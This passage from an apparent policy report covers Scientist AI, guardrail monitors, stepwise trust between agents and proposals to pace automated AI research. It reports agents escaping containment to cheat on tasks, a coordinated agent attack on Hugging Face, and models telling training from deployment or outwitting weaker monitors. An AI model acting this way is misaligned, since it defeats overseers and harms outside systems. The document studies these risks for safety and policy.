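A second reply is that trust can grow in steps. People first check a fairly weak agent thoroughly. That agent helps them study a slightly stronger one, which then helps with the next. Because the difference in ability is small at each step, the weaker agent may still be able to evaluate the stronger one. The experiment with Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 resembles one such step, although people at Anthropic could still examine both models.

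This plan depends on the first agent being trustworthy and on each assessment being right. If one assessment wrongly clears a misaligned agent, that agent will help produce the evidence about its successor. Honest mistakes can spread the same way. Each step therefore needs some evidence that doesn't come from the previous agent.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest several ways to get it. Researchers could give an agent the notes from a finished project whose results came too late to be in its training data, and see whether it reaches the right conclusions. They could ask non-experts to supervise work that experts can grade, which would show whether a method of oversight makes up for a lack of knowledge. Or one team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them. These exercises would let researchers approximately grade answers to some questions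 they otherwise couldn't grade.

The circularity objection is therefore a strong argument against letting agents decide whether the next model is safe, but not against using them to invent tools that people can test independently.

Chen and colleagues propose a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the promising ones. They note that agents can't work on a fault nobody has thought to measure. They also note that some faults may appear only after days of work, so each test would be slow and alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities.

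### A predictor without goals

Bengio proposes using a different kind of AI for safety research, which he calls Scientist AI. He told 80,000 Hours that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer to a question is to be true.

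Suppose a new training method raises a model's score on an honesty test, and someone asks whether the model will also be honest outside the test. The world model might suggest two theories: that the model has become more honest, with a probability of 60 per cent, or that it has learned to recognise the test, with a probability of 40 per cent. If the first theory gives a 90 per cent chance of honesty outside the test and the second gives 20 per cent, the inference machine combines them:

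0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

The answer is 62 per cent, along with the theories behind it. A real system could not list every possible theory, so a neural network would have to approximate this calculation. Under the proposal, the system keeps considering several explanations because an AI that commits to one too early can be confidently wrong, which is dangerous when people rely on its estimates of risk.

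Scientist AI would also learn from text differently from a chatbot. Developers first train a chatbot to imitate what people write, including their lies and their attempts to get their way. Scientist AI would instead treat a sentence as evidence that somebody wrote it, and estimate separately whether it is true. It could learn a great deal about deception without being trained to imitate it.

Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act to be dangerous. Their proposed Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could do little except report probabilities. Because it would have no preference about what happens next, it would have nothing to gain from a misleading answer.

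Developers can't remove the goals just by leaving out an instruction to pursue them. If they rewarded a predictor when its forecasts came true, it could learn to influence events. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail may cause customers to withdraw their money and make the bank fail. Scientist AI would therefore learn from a fixed set of data, and its training would never reward it for what happened after it gave an answer. Users could also ask it what would happen if nobody saw its forecast.

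### Guarding other agents

Bengio and colleagues expect companies to build agents anyway, so they also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action will cause a specified harm and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. Developers could set a lower threshold for more serious harms. If a research agent tried to edit a successor's training data, for example, the estimate would account for both innocent and harmful explanations for the change.

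This use doesn't require companies to give up their agents, but its conditions are hard to meet. The guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it monitors, or the agent may find a harmful action that looks safe to the guardrail. Small risks also add up. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is almost 10 per cent, even though a guardrail might reasonably approve each action. A guardrail must therefore track the total risk as well as judge each action.

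### Progress at LawZero

Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that Bengio launched LawZero, a Montréal non-profit, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers to develop this alternative. That August, LawZero (2025) announced a Gates Foundation grant to support the work. LawZero has also studied whether language models can detect a kind of random disruption that developers use during training. A model that can detect it may be able to tell training from real use.

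The organisation's main result so far is theoretical. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a formal safety case in July 2026. In the full argument, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to show that training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that secretly works towards a harmful outcome. They express this as an upper limit:

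chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Suppose we group possible predictors by how closely they match the ideal answers. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance would be at most 1 in 10,000.

Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because a serious plot would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot might have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of 100 users to let the chatbot seriously harm them all. If each of these 10,000 errors had an independent 1 per cent chance, the chance of all of them occurring would be 1 in 10^20,000. They expect *C* to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers, so it does not directly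 favour a plot.

The chatbot figure is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. Errors in neural networks often have a common cause. A predictor that had wrongly learned to treat gradual emotional manipulation as harmless could make all 10,000 errors because of that one flaw. Training should penalise such a flaw, which is why the design requires a minimum share of safety questions. But a flaw that affects only a narrow set of questions might hardly change the overall score.

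Nobody can calculate *C* or *R* in practice. Researchers could disprove the claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find any would not prove it. The proof is simple once one accepts that *C* has a limit, so the dispute is about whether *C* and *R* are small. The case also leaves out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, and the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. Bengio and colleagues do not yet have a complete procedure for separating claims from facts in the training data, and they leave most experimental testing to future work.

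### Whether a predictor could replace an agent

A pure predictor could do some useful research. Scientists could ask it for theories that explain a puzzling result and for the experiment that would best distinguish between them. For example, if one theory predicts that a drug kills a cell and another predicts that it doesn't, testing the drug would help scientists choose between them. People would then run the experiment, as they did to test hypotheses from Google's co-scientist.

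The predictor might be especially useful in safety research. Chen and colleagues want models that forecast whether an experiment will work, so that researchers can use their computing power on the most promising experiments. A system that weighs whole theories should also be good at combining related evidence, which is the problem that worries Bowkis and colleagues. If ten studies share an assumption, a theory in which that assumption is false would weaken all ten at once. People would still find it hard to tell whether the predictor had weighed the evidence correctly, because an honest system can be wrong. The arguments for its accuracy apply in the limit of ever more data and computing power.

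Scientist AI would help less when carrying out the research is the slow part. Wen's agents made progress by writing code, running experiments and changing their plans when something failed. A predictor could advise on each step, but if a person had to carry out the steps, the research would go at that person's pace. Connecting the predictor to software that carries out its advice would remove this delay, but it would also remove much of the argument that Scientist AI is safe.

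Making this connection would not be difficult. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues explain that someone could repeatedly ask the system what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, and give the system the new observations. A short program could run this loop. To prevent this, they propose a guardrail, strong security and regulation, but someone who stole the predictor could leave out the guardrail.

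Such an agent could still be easier to supervise than today's agents, because its goal would be written in a program that people can read and a separate predictor could check each step. But a plan for reaching a goal may include harmful steps even if the system that wrote it has no goals of its own. LawZero itself is now working on agentic versions, but its current safety case does not cover them.

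The proposal also has to compete with agents that already do valuable work. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published in September 2026, points to agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, which gives companies good reason to want an alternative. But customers pay for finished work, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that commercial and military competition favours more autonomous systems. A guardrail has better prospects because a company could add it to agents it already uses, provided the checks were not too slow or too cautious.

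The guardrail would still have to match the ability of the best agents, and LawZero started with far less money than the companies building those agents. In the long term, LawZero plans to train a new system from scratch, since a model first trained to imitate people may keep some of their drives. In the short term, it plans to adapt an existing frontier model, which could be ready much sooner but would come from the kind of training Bengio distrusts.

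## Proposals to slow automated AI research until safeguards exist

Automated alignment researchers and Scientist AI both need time to mature, and AI companies may automate their own research before either is ready. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter later had more than 1,300 signatories.

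Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reports that the letter's signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. By a rough count on the first evening, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's had signed. Elon Musk's AI company was missing, which matters because a pacing agreement would need every leading developer.

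The signatories wanted the option to slow down but were not yet asking anyone to use it, which let people sign even if they disagreed about whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought this wording understated the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed as much about whether a bridge would collapse, it would be closed immediately.

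### The three claims behind the letter

IFP, the Institute for Progress, separates the letter into three claims:

1. AI companies are close to fully automating AI research.
2. Automating it would pose serious risks.
3. Building the option to pace it is a good way to address those risks.

IFP finds that the first claim has empirical support but remains uncertain. Models are clearly getting better at writing code for experiments, but the evidence that they can choose worthwhile experiments is weaker. IFP cites a simple METR forecast in which AI automates more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032, about four years later than the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested.

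The second claim is harder to test. IFP considers the risks plausible because faster research could bring dangerous abilities sooner and leave people overseeing less of the work. Speed matters in biology, for example, because defences against a new virus need factories and equipment, while an attacker mostly lacks knowledge, which AI can supply. A company could also gain a great deal of power by keeping to itself models far more capable than any the public can use, though IFP calls this risk speculative.

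The letter doesn't define "pacing", and whether the third claim is right depends on the definition. In IFP's version, officials would specify in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers, building medical applications, or safety research. AI could still improve much faster than it does today. IFP does not argue that current systems justify such a step.

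Its 23 recommendations are therefore preparations, chosen partly because they would cost little or bring other benefits if automated research proved harmless. Under them, Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year and let it place staff inside AI companies. The centre would also write guidelines on risk thresholds and human oversight. Other recommendations cover tools for verifying agreements, defences against cyber and biological attacks, and tighter export controls on chips and chip-making equipment.

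This approach makes the recommendations easier to accept, but it postpones the hardest decision, where to set the thresholds. IFP's argument for starting now is partly political. After a serious incident, frightened voters might demand a crude measure such as a ban on new data centres, which would hold back useful AI along with dangerous research.

### Four ways to pace research

A government or a group of companies could limit automated research in at least four ways:

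| Limit | What to measure | Who could verify it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for research agents | Chip-hours that agents spend on AI research | Data-centre inspectors, with help from chip makers and intelligence agencies | Better methods get more research out of the same chips |
| Rate of capability growth | Gains on agreed tests, including by unreleased models | Outside evaluators with access to internal models | Scores are imprecise, and a company can hold back its best model |
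| Human sign-off | Approvals of named steps, such as launching a large training run | Evaluators inside the company who can read its logs | People approve work they don't understand |
| Pause until there is evidence of safety | Whether the evidence meets a standard set beforehand | A regulator or independent reviewers | The standard clears a dangerous system, or no system can ever meet it |

Computing power is the easiest of these to observe, because advanced chips sit in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. IFP describes four tools for checking what the chips are doing. Meters could measure power use, from which the type of work could be inferred, and secure hardware in the chips could confirm certain facts about that work. Inspectors could re-run a sample of jobs and check whether the results match what the operator reported. A trusted AI system could examine confidential records,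 report only whether the operator had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped.

Re-running a small random sample of a company's jobs can catch a large violation. If 1 per cent of the jobs break the rules, a sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only one job in 10,000 breaks the rules, the chance falls to 3 per cent. Sampling also covers only the jobs a company declares, so IFP wants intelligence agencies to look for undeclared computing power, such as secret data centres, much as they track nuclear material.

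None of these tools is mature, and by an optimistic count barely 50 people worldwide work on them. Research agents are also hard to single out. An agent improving a company's training code and an agent fixing a customer's website both run a finished model, so power readings may not distinguish them.

A fixed limit on chips would also weaken quickly. IFP notes that training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a training run that would take ten times the limit today would fit within it next year. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and they would need to know how fast the companies' secret methods were improving.

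A cap on capability growth avoids this problem because it applies to the result. But METR's analyses of Anthropic's acceleration gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, so nobody could say with confidence whether the company had complied with a cap of 1.5 times. Developers also discover what a model can do only after training it, when they may already have exceeded the cap. A required delay before a new model starts work on its successor would be easier to enforce, though a company could compensate by making a larger jump in capability each time.

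Scientists from China and the West proposed human sign-off more than two years before the letter. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, a group including Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao agreed on several red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create new systems with similar or greater abilities, without explicit human approval and assistance.

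This rule needs little new technology and would apply equally in both countries. But a company could comply by having one manager approve a month of work by thousands of agents. A useful rule would limit how much work one approval can cover and require the person to record what they checked. Inspectors could then occasionally slip a flawed proposal into the queue to see whether anyone rejected it.

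Pauses tied to evidence put the burden of proof on the developer. The companies' own thresholds are partly a voluntary version of this idea, and any legal version would face the same disputes. Methods for auditing a model's aims are also unreliable enough that a regulator could end a pause too early. If it insisted on near-certainty instead, a pause meant to last months could last years.

### Amodei's call for a slowdown

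In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter he had signed, calling in September for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models now. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also cited the attack on Hugging Face, in which a large group of agents pursued a goal together against targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

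The attack did little economic damage. Amodei worries that in six to twelve months, equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He doesn't show how he arrived at these figures, so they are best read as the judgement of someone who sees unreleased models.

He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the problems that researchers needed to study. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, and he believes that one or two extra years spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that time will still matter when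 AI does most of the alignment research. Automation could make each extra month more valuable, provided companies use their agents for safety work and people can check the results.

Amodei proposes three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, as Anthropic has begun to do with METR. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He says pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and having outsiders confirm it, not halting training.

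The first step does not slow anything by itself, but it would let outsiders check a later promise to slow down. It is also the only one of the three that a company can take alone. The second may require government help because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable.

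On 3 September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) urged AI companies to negotiate a pacing framework immediately, before any legislation, and let third parties verify it. The five legislators, from New York, Illinois and California, expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not see this as a replacement for government action.

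The White House chose a looser arrangement, a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six AI companies signed with President Trump (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Amodei, the accord also encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators. Those steps could make later limits easier to verify, but a voluntary accord gives a company little protection against a competitor that ignores it.

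### What the law requires inside a company

Any law meant to pace automated research has to cover models that a company uses but hasn't released. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act partly do this by requiring safety frameworks that cover internal deployment. But IFP points out that neither law requires companies to disclose anything specific to automated research. Neither would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 does protect employees who report work they reasonably believe creates a catastrophic danger. Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

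Several bills in Congress would give the federal government more information. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require developers to report an internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could materially accelerate or automate AI research. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would require confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from internal use, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours. These reports could help officials see when to act, but they would not slow the research.

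The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes much closer to pacing. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that under the draft, the government could place evaluators inside AI companies and require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Developers would also be liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. The draft would write two of Amodei's ideas, embedded evaluators and a speed limit, into law.

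Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of tasks that models can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double five times in that period, from about one week of human work to more than seven months. Transformer also describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Approval at release would come too late to affect research the model had already done inside the company. The latest version of the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None of these bills had become law by early December 2026.

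States could lose their power to set stricter rules if Congress overrode their laws. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should primarily set a minimum, with states free to do more in most areas. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they comply with every AI regulation. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

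In the European Union, people disagree about whether existing law applies. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says the European Commission asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the exemption puts such testing beyond the Act.

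The difficult case is an agent that escapes from a laboratory test and attacks real systems. The developer can argue that this was only a test, while a regulator can reply that it was no longer confined to the laboratory once it affected other people's computers. It is easier to argue that automated research inside the company is exempt, even though that research may do more to speed up AI.

METR has tried to inform the public without waiting for legislation. Regular assessments of whole companies, like the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report*, would let the public learn about the risk of losing control of a model while the model was still in internal use. But these assessments are voluntary, so a company can decline the next one. It may also be most inclined to redact the evidence most relevant to deciding how fast AI research should proceed.

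### The case against slowing down

Slower progress could delay economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases. Supporters of pacing take these delays seriously. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

IFP replies that companies could move computing power from automated AI research to applications such as AlphaFold, so that people would benefit more from the AI that already exists. This is convincing where existing models are good enough. But if a cure depends on a much more capable model, delaying the model may delay the cure. That delay may be shorter than it seems if there are already more promising ideas than laboratories and clinical trials can test.

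Critics also asked why the industry wanted Washington to stop work that AI companies could in theory stop themselves. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists this among the immediate responses to the letter, along with accusations of virtue signalling, regulatory capture and naivety about China.

The usual answer is that the companies face a prisoner's dilemma (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Two companies may both prefer slowing down together to racing each other, but each gains by racing if the other slows down and loses its position if it slows down alone. Both therefore race unless something makes their promises to slow down binding.

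This explains why a company won't stop by itself, but it doesn't justify doing nothing. Mowshowitz thinks every leading company spends far too little on safety and would benefit commercially from spending more. If he is right, each could move some researchers from capabilities to alignment without waiting for its competitors.

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. A limit on progress could protect today's leading companies from newcomers, and an agreement between them to slow down could look like a cartel. O'Callahan, who signed the letter, replies in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that the signatories he knows are sincere. This reasonably answers the charge of hype, but sincere people can still write rules that suit their employers.

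In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. This is a stronger argument against letting Anthropic set the limits than against having limits at all. A public body could set them and apply them only to companies with enough computing power to automate research on a large scale, which would spare most newcomers.

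The most difficult objection is that rivals may not slow down. IFP estimates that American models are about eight months ahead of Chinese ones. That lead would disappear in as many months if American companies stopped improving their models and Chinese companies kept up their present pace. Chinese progress would probably slow somewhat, however, because some of it comes from training on the outputs of American models. IFP cites a US industry estimate that preventing such training would add about seven months to the lead.

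IFP wants to use export controls and better security to extend the American lead over China, in the best case to more than two years. American companies could then spend more time on safety. But these measures could also make an agreement harder to reach, since a Chinese official could reasonably see American proposals for pacing as another way to slow countries that are trying to catch up.

If the United States and China accept the same cap on the rate of progress, China stays eight months behind for as long as the cap lasts. If they instead accept the same ceiling on capability, American companies stop when they reach it and Chinese companies can catch up. The United States therefore has reason to prefer the first rule and China the second, even though each rule formally treats the countries equally.

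The United States and China both have an interest in avoiding AI that neither can control. IFP points out that the United States and the Soviet Union verified nuclear agreements without trusting each other, and Amodei welcomes a new hotline between Washington and Beijing for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can help after an incident, but it can't show whether a data centre is running forbidden research. IFP thinks that with present technology, a reliable international agreement would probably need large-scale inspections or data-centre shutdowns, so an attempt to slow AI research could become an attempt to pause it.
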